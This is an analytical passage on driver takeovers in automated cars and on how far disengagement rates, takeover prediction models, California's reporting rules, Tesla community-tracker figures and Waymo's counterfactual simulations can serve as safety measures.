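In a separate review, Wang and Zhou classed a takeover as safety-critical if it met at least one of nine indicators of danger. Some indicators concern the vehicle ahead, such as a time to collision under 2 seconds in the five seconds after the automation switched off. Others concern only the car itself, including braking harder than 5 m/s², being more than 0.85 m from the lane centre, and being less than a second from crossing a lane line. Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 m/s, and reviewers used the video and signals to label the circumstances of 749 safety-critical events. An event could have several labels.

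| Circumstance | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead | 323 | 43.1% |
| Sharp bend | 122 | 16.3% |
| Large or very close vehicle nearby | 107 | 14.3% |
| Vehicle cutting in suddenly | 82 | 10.9% |
| Merge, split or other change in the lane lines | 69 | 9.2% |
| Lane lines hard to see | 58 | 7.7% |
| Oncoming traffic | 29 | 3.9% |

Sharp bends, changing lane layouts and poorly visible lines together received 249 labels, so they could account for up to a third of the events. The categories differ from those in the March analysis, but a larger role for the road is to be expected when events can include cars with nothing in front of them.

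Poorly visible lines may still be under-represented. The two lane indicators work only when confidence in the lane lines is above 0.5, and 1,767 of the 5,781 takeovers (31%) had no valid lane position. If a car lost both lines, another indicator, such as sudden steering by the driver, would have to flag the takeover. The shares also describe only the reviewed events. Several indicators are designed to flag the most extreme 2% of takeovers, so they would label some events "critical" even in a fleet that never came near a crash.

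The rapid-closing events were more serious than the typical clip in the March set. Their minimum time to collision after the takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds, and their peak braking had a median of 3.3 m/s². In 17% of them, the driver braked harder than 5 m/s². These numbers partly reflect how the events were selected, since either a low time to collision or hard braking could qualify an event for the set.

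In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing events (30%), the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the log, appeared in it late, or didn't match it. Wang and Zhou do not attribute this to any particular sensor or controller. They had no access to data on which vehicle the factory system was following, so a vehicle's absence from the log doesn't prove that the system missed it. Because of these discrepancies, a search based only on recorded time to collision would overlook some of the events most worth studying.

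### Closing faster than a human driver would

In one event, the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead, but the factory system barely changed its speed for much of the approach, and the driver then braked sharply. Given the same measurements, two standard models of how people follow other vehicles would have started slowing the car earlier. Wang and Zhou tested whether such differences could help predict a disengagement.

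Their measure is based on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or one divided by time to collision. They fitted a model to 822 takeovers in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds afterwards. While the car is closing, the fitted acceleration is

a = −3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming

where v is the car's speed in m/s and s is the gap in metres. The model applies a delay of about a third of a second to the gap and the looming. On drivers it had not been fitted to, it predicted the gap over five seconds with a median error of 1.34 m when given the actual movement of the vehicle ahead.

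The car described at the start was doing 30 m/s, 40 m behind a van doing 25 m/s. Looming is 5 / 40 = 0.125 per second, and the model brakes at about 2.2 m/s². If the automation does nothing, one second later the gap is 35 m and looming is 5 / 35 = 0.143. If the simulated driver has by then cut the closing speed to 3.5 m/s with a gap of 35.6 m, looming in the simulation is 0.098. The excess looming is the difference, about 0.045. This is large, since nine-tenths of the moments Wang and Zhou analysed were below 0.015.

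Of 1,887 episodes in which a car under automation began closing on another vehicle, 308 ended in a disengagement within three seconds. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car closed faster than the model of human braking predicted. Each additional 0.01 of this excess looming went with about 20% higher odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second (interval 11–31%).

Excess looming added very little to the forecast, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. This means that, given one random quarter-second that ended in a disengagement and one that did not, the model ranks them correctly 76.5% of the time instead of 75.6%. The simpler model already used closing speed, looming and how fast looming was changing, which together captured most of the useful information. Wang and Zhou also found no clear advantage over a decision-tree model that used recent speeds and gaps directly.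 The human reference is more useful for interpreting an approach than for predicting its outcome.

They also tested alarms based on the model. At a setting that raised a false alarm in 5.3% of episodes without a disengagement, the model detected 148 of the 308 disengagements (48%), but only 90 (29%) at least a second beforehand. If a car closed on other vehicles 30 times an hour, that setting would produce about 1.6 false alarms an hour. There could be more in busy traffic, because the 5.3% rate was measured in stretches where the driver had touched nothing and no disengagement occurred within a minute.

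### Visible cues and false alarms

Wang and colleagues report much more hopeful figures in their March analysis of ADAS-TO. Of the 285 critical clips, 59.3% contained a useful visual cue at least three seconds before the takeover, and 57.2% already had one five seconds before. In one clip, the vision-language model identified a red light and the brake lights of the vehicle ahead at five seconds, while a conventional warning based on time to collision would have triggered at about two.

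Cues appeared early in 63.7% of the traffic clips, 47.4% of those with degraded infrastructure and 37.5% of those in adverse conditions. Brake lights are visible from far away, whereas worn lane lines may be noticeable only up close. Camera-based warnings would therefore help least where lane detection is already difficult.

Wang and colleagues showed the model all three frames together and prompted it to look for early cues that preceded the critical event. It could therefore recognise a braking van in the last frame and then look for the van in the first. A warning system on the road has only the earlier frames and no information that an emergency is coming.

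More importantly, every clip contained an emergency, so the test could not produce a false alarm. Red lights, brake lights and slow vehicles are also common in drives where the automation or the driver handles them without difficulty. If the model also found a cue in 59.3% of ordinary clips, its cues would not help predict which clips lead to danger.

The rarity of critical takeovers makes false alarms decisive. BATON has about 20 takeovers per hour of assisted driving, and 1.8% of ADAS-TO's takeovers are critical. Combining the two gives roughly one critical takeover every 2.7 hours, or one in every 1,000 ten-second stretches of driving. The datasets contain different drivers and systems, so this is only a rough guide. Suppose a system warns before 59.3% of critical takeovers but also raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary stretches:

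| In 100,000 ten-second stretches | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stretches | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 59 | 4,995 |

Only 59 of the 5,054 alarms, or 1.2%, would precede a critical takeover, and the driver would get 18 false alarms an hour. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 37% and leave one false alarm every 2.8 hours. The 59.3% figure is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how often the model would give false alarms.

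Published false-alarm rates suggest that the 5% is realistic. *Beyond the Beep*, by Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues at the dashcam company Nexar (2026), reports results for the company's collision-prediction system, BADAS-2.0. The system predicted 91.3% of events, on average 1.31 seconds ahead, and raised false alarms in 4.6% of clips in a separate test. If it made one decision every ten seconds of driving, that rate would mean about 17 false alarms an hour, although clips chosen for a test may be harder than ordinary driving.

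Goldshmidt and colleagues also show why a longer average warning isn't necessarily better. Their smallest model detected fewer events (85.5%) but had a longer average warning (1.46 seconds). It missed the events that developed late, and the average excludes missed events.

To address false alarms, the Florida group trained a follow-up system that decides once a second whether to stay silent, keep watching or alert the driver (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026, *Observe Before You Alert*). In tests on dashcam footage, the system was right in 18.8% of the seconds when it chose to alert. About two-thirds of the test videos contained a dangerous event, so the share of correct alerts would be much lower in ordinary driving.

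On 221 expert-reviewed takeover clips from ADAS-TO, the system gave an alert in the last five seconds before 88.7% of the takeovers. Because the system alerts very often, this figure means little without the share of five-second spans that contain an alert in similar drives with no takeover. The precision, F1 and balanced accuracy published for the dashcam test together imply that the system alerted in about 40% of the seconds that did not call for an alert. If alerts came at random in 40% of seconds, 92% of five-second spans would contain at least one (1 − 0.6⁵). Real alerts cluster, which lowers that figure, and the rate on the takeover clips may differ. A later step also merges the alerts into fewer warnings.

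The follow-up also tested a general vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without further training. It gave an alert in the last five seconds of 3.2% of the clips. It is a small model, and the clips and instructions differed from those in March, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the gap between 3.2% and 59.3% suggests that performance can depend heavily on whether a model must detect that something is wrong without being told.

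### Takeovers before the driver moves

BATON provides the stricter test because it uses whole drives, including the long stretches in which nothing happens. Wang and colleagues gave models five seconds of data and had them predict whether a takeover would follow within three seconds. In the detection test, the data included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. The anticipation test excluded those signals, and the data before each takeover had to end at least a second before the driver first acted.

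They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. Perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing scores the base rate, which is the share of samples followed by a takeover.

| Test | Base rate | XGBoost on the car's signals | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, driver inputs included | 0.120 | 0.479 | 0.514 |
| Anticipation, driver inputs withheld | 0.035 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Most of the models' apparent ability to predict takeovers came from seeing the driver begin one. At one false alarm per hour, the detection models, which could see the driver begin to take over, caught 28% of takeovers. The best anticipation model, which had to predict a takeover before it began, caught 2 of 92 (about 2%).

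The best anticipation score is twice the base rate, so the remaining signals carry some information. On a second set of drives with 160 takeovers, the score was 0.102 against a base rate of 0.039, though the researchers had also used those drives to tune the models. More history did not help, as models that used the previous 30 or 60 seconds scored between 0.033 and 0.070. The same kinds of model did well on detection, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the data lack the information needed to anticipate takeovers.

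These results are consistent with the visual cues in ADAS-TO, because BATON's models had to predict every takeover, including those for exits, red lights and personal preference. A camera may show a hazard five seconds ahead but not whether the driver will let the automation handle it. It may also show an empty road just before a driver switches the automation off. BATON's low scores show that current signals are weak predictors of when drivers will act, but dangerous takeovers might be easier to foresee than the rest. The looming analysis comes closer to testing this by comparing similar approaches to a vehicle ahead. Its forecast was better than chance but missed half of the disengagements at a 5% false-alarm rate.

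Vision-language models did poorly on BATON even when the task was only detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.202 and GPT-4o scored 0.196, compared with a base rate of 0.120. Both are older models, and they were given only three moments from each five-second sample. Openpilot's driving model also predicts its own disengagements. It scored 0.293 on the five test drives for which its predictions were still available, while XGBoost scored 0.771 on the same samples.

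BATON's driver-facing camera provides a little of the missing information. Adding the driver's posture raised the XGBoost model's anticipation score from 0.056 to 0.070. Wang and colleagues think better measurements of gaze, or physiological signals such as heart rate, are more promising than larger models.

Even detection is less reliable for some takeovers than for others. The models detected 79% of takeovers in which only automated steering switched off, but only 30% of those in which steering and speed control switched off together and the driver had to take over both tasks at once.

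## Does a lower disengagement rate mean a safer system?

People usually express a disengagement rate as miles per disengagement, the distance a fleet drives under automation divided by the number of times the automation switches off. A higher figure does not necessarily mean a safer system, because drivers often take over when the system would have handled the situation. The figure therefore depends on drivers' habits as well as on how often the system fails.

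Suppose drivers of system A take over every 100 miles, and one takeover in 50 is needed to prevent a crash. Drivers of system B take over every 400 miles, and one in five is needed.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per takeover | 100 | 400 |
| Share of takeovers that are needed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Miles per needed takeover | 5,000 | 2,000 |

B looks four times better by miles per takeover, yet its drivers have to step in to prevent trouble 2.5 times as often. Published figures generally include only the first row, because the second requires someone to judge whether each takeover was necessary.

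### What California asked for

The best-known rates come from California, which required companies testing self-driving prototypes to report disengagements to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The legislature allowed testing in 2012, the DMV issued its first rules in 2014, and driverless testing became legal in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

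Each company filed a yearly report on how many miles its cars drove in autonomous mode, and when and why they left that mode. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. In a car with no driver, it counted if someone had to deactivate the technology for safety.

Under that definition, switching the system off to go to lunch did not count as a disengagement. But when the California DMV abolished the reporting requirement, its *Final Statement of Reasons* described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrow wording would report fewer disengagements than one that followed the broad reading, even if their cars drove identically.

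The reports never covered takeovers in consumer cars with partial automation, such as a customer's Tesla or Cadillac. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists what companies could leave out, including systems below Level 3, simulation, and driving on private roads or in other states.

Companies could also leave out cars operating commercially under a deployment permit. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All the companies' test driving in the last reporting year totaled only about 9 million miles, so much of Waymo's driving must have been left out of the reports.

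### From yearly filings to a league table

Anyone could divide each company's miles by its disengagements and rank the companies by the result. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) describes 48 reports in which performance varied widely between companies. The companies' cars drove over 2 million miles, up from about 500,000 in the previous reporting period.

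The campaign group Consumer Watchdog also used the filings to argue, in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, that the cars still needed human drivers. In 2026, it pointed out that Nuro, which was working with Uber on a robotaxi service, had dropped from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

Nuro's cars were disengaging about three times as often per mile. Worse software, harder routes or stricter instructions to test drivers could each explain the difference, and the two averages are not enough to tell which. The California DMV cautioned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

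The last reports came out on 20 February 2026 and cover more than 9 million test miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025. The previous year's total was less than half that, according to the California DMV's release *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*.

Driverless cars covered 4.192 million of the 9 million miles. They have no test driver to take over as a precaution, so these miles probably include few disengagements. If all the disengagements happened in the other 4.8 million miles, a statewide rate based on the full 9 million would be just over half the rate for cars with a test driver.

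### The rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately and others later, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules ended disengagement reporting, which the DMV concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

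That conclusion closely follows the comments companies submitted. They argued that test drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, and that other measures relate more directly to safety. They also objected to the work of reporting events unrelated to safety. The DMV had at first considered expanding disengagement reporting, which the industry collectively opposed.

A 2024 California bill, *CA AB3061*, would have required companies to report disengagements, collisions and traffic violations from July 2025, for cars in both testing and commercial service. The proposal did not take effect, and deployed cars were still exempt in February 2026. One advantage of a broad count over a selective one is that outsiders can sort the events themselves instead of relying on the company to decide which ones matter.

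The new rules require a report whenever a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the car, because of which the system cannot be relied on to keep doing its share of that work. This includes cases where performance is "degraded or inhibited".

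This duty began 120 days after the rules took effect. If they took effect on the day they were adopted, it began on 26 August 2026. Companies must file a report for each month around the middle of the next month. The last yearly filings stopped at 30 November 2025, so neither kind of report appears to cover the almost nine months in between.

Companies must report these takeovers even when their own simulations predict that the car would not have crashed.

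They must also report several other things:

- the miles driven in autonomous mode each month, with separate totals for cars with and without a test driver
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it
- braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more
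- crashes, in the format that federal regulators use

Police can also issue notices for traffic violations, and companies must pass those notices on to the DMV. The braking reports are particularly useful because a car can brake hard for no good reason and stay in autonomous mode, which doesn't count as a disengagement.

The new count of takeovers should come closer to the last row of the table for A and B, but it depends heavily on what a company considers a malfunction. If every component is working but the car misjudges a gap while merging and the test driver brakes, the phrase "degraded or inhibited" might cover the mistake, but a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Ford's BlueCruise was designed to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, so a definition based on malfunctions might exclude a takeover made because the system ignored one.

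Companies also have an incentive to prefer the narrow reading, because a company that applies to change the scope of its driverless testing must report the previous year's system failures. Outsiders may find it hard to check the company's choices, because the version available through public-records requests may omit confidential business information.

### The same software, a different rate

Even if every company used the same definition, the choice of roads could reverse a ranking. In this example, company X's cars do better than Y's both in the city and on motorways:

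| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per takeover in the city | 50 | 40 |
| Miles per takeover on motorways | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of miles in the city | 90% | 10% |
| Miles per takeover overall | 55 | 276 |

Y looks five times better overall because it does most of its driving where takeovers are rare. Separate rates for each type of road would fix this comparison, though one company's city streets may still be much harder to drive than another's.

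Drivers can change the rate just as much. Suppose a car gets into ten doubtful situations in 1,000 miles and would mishandle one of them. A cautious driver takes over in all ten, or once every 100 miles. A permissive driver waits to see what the car does and takes over only in the one it mishandles, or once in 1,000 miles. The software is the same in both cases, but the permissive driver has less time to prevent a crash.

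A company that wants to rank higher therefore has a reason to tell its drivers to wait before intervening. At 30 mph, the car travels another 13 metres for each extra second they wait. Nobody can tell from the rate whether this has happened, because the count falls both when software improves and when drivers become slower to intervene. The California DMV acknowledged part of the problem when it wrote that the new data should reflect performance instead of "conservative safety practices".

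A yearly average also combines different versions of the software. If a fleet drives half its miles at 100 miles per takeover and, after an update, the other half at 1,000, its average is 182 miles per takeover, which describes neither version. Even an average for a single version number of Tesla's FSD can have this problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla replaced hand-written rules for highway driving with a neural network in September 2024, partway through version 12.5. Counting only the later builds made the improvement in highway miles per disengagement look much steadier.

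Failures that lead to no takeover, such as a brief loss of the lane, also flatter the rate because the miles still count.

### When a change in the rate is informative

The rate is most useful for following one fleet over time. If the routes, drivers and rules for taking over stay the same, a lasting change in the rate probably reflects a change in the software. The fleet also needs enough takeovers to rule out chance. Suppose a fleet has 40 takeovers in the 10,000 miles before an update and 20 in the next 10,000. If the update had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time. With four takeovers before and two after, the rate also halves, but a difference at least as large as that one would occur 69% of the time by chance.

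The causes of takeovers can be more informative than the total. A fleet's overall rate may stay the same while takeovers in roadworks double and takeovers in rain halve, and engineers could use that breakdown to see where to look. In California's new reports, companies must choose a cause for each system failure from categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. They must also describe the event in plain language and give its coordinates to four decimal places, or within about 11 metres.

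Researchers who can obtain the reports could use the coordinates in them to visit the site and check its lane markings, which they cannot do with BATON's benchmark. But California's system has a single category for "road surface or traffic conditions", so a worn surface and a traffic jam can get the same code. Researchers would have to rely on the written descriptions to tell them apart.

### What Tesla owners record

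Tesla evidently tracks the miles between FSD disengagements but does not publish them, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek. Outsiders rely instead on volunteers who log disengagements for the FSD Community Tracker.

The tracker's contributors distinguish critical disengagements, such as those that avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light, from non-critical ones, such as those made because the car is in the wrong lane or as a courtesy to another driver. They are trying to fill in the second row of the table for A and B, which California's yearly reports lacked. But each volunteer decides what was unsafe, and nobody can find out what the car would have done without the takeover. According to Fortune (2025), volunteers record problems on the car's screen during the drive, and the most active contributors receive weekly recognition.

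In mid-2025, the tracker showed about 340 miles per critical disengagement for the latest version of FSD. By June 2026, the figure was several times higher, but it had also swung wildly from one version to the next. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the underlying data, which come from 387 testers:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
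|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

Version 14.1's figure was 21 times better than version 13.2's, but most of that gain disappeared with version 14.2. Roth concludes that the drop is mostly an artefact. Only a small group with early access used version 14.1, so a few clean drives could have produced its figure, whereas version 14.2 went to about 1.5 million cars with a free trial.

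This explanation is plausible, but some of Roth's evidence for it is weak. Roth argues that the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moved", from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share of drives with one therefore rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, more than fivefold, which matches the fall in miles. Roth also rules out an influx of inexperienced users, because excluding testers with under 50 miles changed the results by no more than half a percentage point. For version 14.1, though, excluding those testers lowers the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%.

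The margins of error do not settle the question either. Roth calls the 95% interval for version 14.1 extremely wide, but the accompanying code plots it as 9,138 to 9,388 miles per critical disengagement. An interval that narrow would normally require about 20,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles of driving, but in 2025 Electrek put the whole dataset at hundreds of thousands of miles. If the figure for 14.1 came from five critical disengagements, a more realistic interval would be about 4,000 to 28,500 miles.

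So the tracker establishes neither a 21-fold improvement nor a collapse. The figures for versions 14.2 and 14.3 are more credible because they agree and come from a wider release. They are about four times as high as the figure for 13.2. That suggests real progress, at least for the sort of owner who volunteers, although the interval for 13.2 is also wide (218 to 670 miles).

The rate also varies widely by location. For the same product, Roth gives 345 miles per critical disengagement in California and 2,524 in Texas. This sevenfold difference could come from easier roads in Texas, different drivers or a small number of events.

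Whether the last version, 14.3, improved on 14.2 depends on which disengagements are counted. Miles per critical disengagement rose slightly, while the share of drives with no disengagement fell from 83.1% to 64.5%. Drivers took over on far more trips, but seldom for something they considered dangerous. Roth attributes the fall to one build, 14.3.2, in which owners reported needless braking and navigation errors, and finds that the share rose again in 14.3.3.

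However, 14.3.3 also added a display of the miles the car has driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver who wants to keep a long streak going may put up with a wrong turn or wait a little longer before braking. The recovery could therefore reflect better software, drivers' greater reluctance to intervene, or both. Comparing cars on the same build with the counter shown and hidden would help separate the two effects.

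These figures run only to June 2026, so they are a poor guide to any version of FSD released since then.

### From disengagements to crashes

According to an old statistic, California's prototypes had one accident for every 178 disengagements. It appears to date from the first few years of the state's reports, when companies drove a small fraction of the distance they drive now. People sometimes use the figure to convert disengagements into crashes, but it depends on how often drivers take over unnecessarily. If a fleet halved its disengagements by eliminating needless ones and had just as many accidents, it would have one accident for every 89 disengagements, which would make the cars look twice as dangerous.

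Roth calculates a modern equivalent for Tesla. The company reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, and the tracker recorded one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per crash. Tesla's crash figure includes only crashes in which an airbag deployed or the car needed a tow, and it covers the whole fleet, while the disengagement data comes from volunteers. The gap between 178 and 2,700 therefore does not show that Tesla's disengagements are 15 times less dangerous.

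Roth also uses the tracker to predict when FSD will match the level at which Waymo removed its safety drivers, an estimated 30,000 city miles between disengagements, or 48,000 miles on all roads. The predicted date is around 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033. But the projection compares disengagements by Waymo's trained test drivers with those that Tesla owners chose to record, and its trend comes from just six data points.

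Even if the trend continued, the date would be less certain than that. Roth reports that the 90% interval for 2032 runs from roughly a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. At one doubling every 0.97 years, a tenfold increase takes just over three years, so the date could be about three years earlier or later.

Even if a driver had to step in for safety only once every 48,000 miles, the car might not be ready to drive alone, because it would then have to handle those situations itself.

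## What evidence would turn takeovers into a safety measure?

A takeover prevents a crash only if the car would have crashed without it, and a recording cannot show that. In the earlier example, the driver braked when the car was 30 m behind a van and closing at 6 m/s. If the automation was never going to brake, the car would have hit the van five seconds later. If it was going to brake at 2 m/s², it needed 9 m to stop closing on the van, so it could have waited another 3.5 seconds and still avoided a crash. The log would be the same in both cases because the driver braked first.

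### Replaying a takeover without the driver

Developers of self-driving cars estimate the missing outcome with counterfactual simulation, which replays a takeover as if the driver had not acted. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to the company's driving around Phoenix, Arizona. All five authors worked for Waymo. Their method has five steps:

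1. Freeze the scene at the disengagement, with the car's recorded position, heading, speed and acceleration.
2. Run the driving software from that moment, in the version the car was using, and simulate its path over the next few seconds.
3. Compare that path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, count no contact.
4. If they do overlap, replace the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and check again.
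5. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Step 4 prevents false collisions. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and drives on. In the recording, the car behind has no reason to brake. Without step 4, that car would drive through the slower, simulated Waymo.

The data cover 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel. The cars had 20 real contacts, and another 27 disengagements ended in contact in simulation. Schwall and colleagues counted two of the real contacts as simulated because the operator had already disengaged the automation and the simulated collision was worse than the real one. That gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Eight of the 47 set off an airbag or probably would have, and none was likely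 to cause severe injuries.

More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. At least 27 did lead to one, so there must have been over 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 230 miles on average. Simulated contacts came about once every 210,000 miles. Counting every disengagement as a prevented collision would have overstated the number of collisions prevented by a factor of roughly a thousand.

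Replay also helps engineers find repeated mistakes. In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo was slowing to turn right when another car tried to pass it on the right.

### How far the result depends on the model

In one simulated collision, a car drove the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would not react, because the driving suggested someone impaired or very tired. If they had modeled an attentive driver, there might have been no collision.

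Waymo's models of other people also give a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Suppose that 60 takeovers each had a 10% chance of ending in contact if the driver had not taken over, and another two had a 90% chance. The expected number of contacts is 60 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 7.8. A simulation using one typical response would probably produce contact only in those two cases. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead, though this would make the modeling more complex.

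The simulated car also has to behave like the real one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that check, for example, whether the simulation reproduces the car's actual hard braking. Researchers could also start replays at moments when nobody took over and measure how often the simulation matches what the automation did in the recording.

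Outsiders cannot do any of this for a consumer car because they do not have its software. Simulating lane keeping also requires generating new images, because once the simulated car moves half a metre from its recorded path, the recorded video no longer shows what its camera would have seen.

Carmakers could run the replays themselves, but they would be choosing the assumptions that determine how safe their own products look. An independent reviewer would need at least the models of other road users and a list of the takeovers the carmaker left out.

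### Can near-crashes stand in for crashes?

A simpler approach is to count takeovers with a very small margin, such as a time to collision under 2 seconds, as a substitute for crashes. This works only if these takeovers and crashes have similar causes, and if places or systems with more of one also have more of the other. The ratio between them must also stay roughly constant when the system changes.

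That last condition is hard to meet with partial automation, because how a near-crash ends depends on the driver. Suppose an update reduces a fleet's near-crashes from 1,000 a month to 800, but drivers now watch the road less, so the share of near-crashes that end in a crash rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Expected crashes would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 a month even though near-crashes fell by 20%.

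Wang and Zhou cite 2010 work by Guo and colleagues on using near-crashes as substitutes for crashes in naturalistic driving. That work predates the sale of Level 2 cars, so it cannot establish that the ratio of near-crashes to crashes holds when automation is steering. Validating the substitution for Level 2 would require near-crashes and crashes from the same fleet with the automation on, and then a check that the result holds on a second system.

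The type of crash matters as well. Schwall and colleagues give these shares for ordinary American traffic on urban roads with limits up to 45 mph:

| Type of collision | Share of police-reported collisions | Share of fatal collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 34% | 5% |
| Leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over | 20% | 27% |
| Striking a pedestrian or cyclist | 2% | 33% |

Time to collision with the vehicle ahead mainly identifies potential rear-end crashes, which are common but seldom fatal on these roads. A measure of how close the car came to leaving its lane would be more relevant to the second row and to lane keeping. The shares would differ on motorways, where drivers use partial automation most, but the same problem would arise. Each kind of near-crash needs its own comparison with the crashes it is supposed to represent.

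### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Crash records let researchers measure crashes directly instead of relying on a substitute. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, used police reports from 17 US states to compare cars that had partial automation with similar cars that did not. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017–2019 and BMW and Mini models from 2013–2017. Cicchino identified each car's equipment from its vehicle identification number and estimated mileage from odometer readings.

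Many cars without partial automation have automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts. Cicchino therefore compared cars with only these features to cars that also had partial automation. A ratio below 1 means the cars with partial automation had fewer crashes per mile, after adjustment for driver age and sex, state and model year.

| Cars and crash type | Motorways and similar roads (95% interval) | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
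|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Nissans with partial automation had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways than Nissans without it. The difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle, so something other than the automation probably explains at least part of it. Buyers who chose the option may drive more carefully, or their cars may have had better headlights. The gap in lane departures on motorways was larger in the dark than in daylight, which supports the headlight explanation.

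Usage rates support the same conclusion. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Volvo's system on for 8–20% of their motorway miles. If Nissan owners used theirs for 20%, and crashes were spread evenly over their miles, a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on would reduce rear-end crashes by 20%. The estimated reduction is 26%, although the interval includes much smaller effects.

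The study doesn't show that the automation is useless either. Cicchino had each car's total mileage but not its mileage by road type. If owners with partial automation did more of their driving on motorways, their motorway crashes per total mile would look too high and their slow-road crashes too low. That would hide a benefit on motorways and create a false one elsewhere. (The paper gives both effects as underestimates, apparently by mistake.)

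Small crash counts make a modest benefit hard to detect. If a system halved crashes while it was on, and was on for 20% of the miles, it would lower a car's overall crash rate by only 10%. Each of the three motorway comparisons has about 70 crashes among cars with partial automation, far too few to distinguish a 10% reduction from none. The systems were also early designs that required hands on the wheel, so the results may not apply to current ones.

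Cicchino concludes that "no convincing evidence" shows partial automation prevents crashes, and reviews two earlier lines of research with similar results. Leslie and colleagues found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise. Adding partial automation to the same Nissan and BMW models did not further reduce insurance claims. The next step would be a study that records when the system is on, so that researchers can compare assisted and manual miles on the same roads.

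### Why crashes take so long to count

Even a study with perfect records of use would need a great many miles, because serious crashes are rare. If they happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives rn ≈ 3, which leads to the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the rate = 3 / n

Waymo's 6.1 million miles included no contact, real or simulated, likely to cause severe injury. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is too short to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes.

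Showing that a Level 2 system has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would require 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. The 5,829 Super Cruise cars that LeBlanc and colleagues followed drove 2.8 million assisted miles in ten months, so at that pace they would need about 89 years. A single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

A maker with millions of cars can accumulate the distance much sooner, but a clean record for one version of its software doesn't show that the next version is safe. Counting less serious crashes gives results sooner, though they are harder to compare with human driving. Schwall and colleagues counted contacts at under 2 mph, which people rarely report, and they cite an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police.

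### What a usable record would contain

Takeovers happen often enough to provide evidence within weeks. To use them as a measure of safety, researchers would need to estimate, for each takeover, the probability p of a crash without it:

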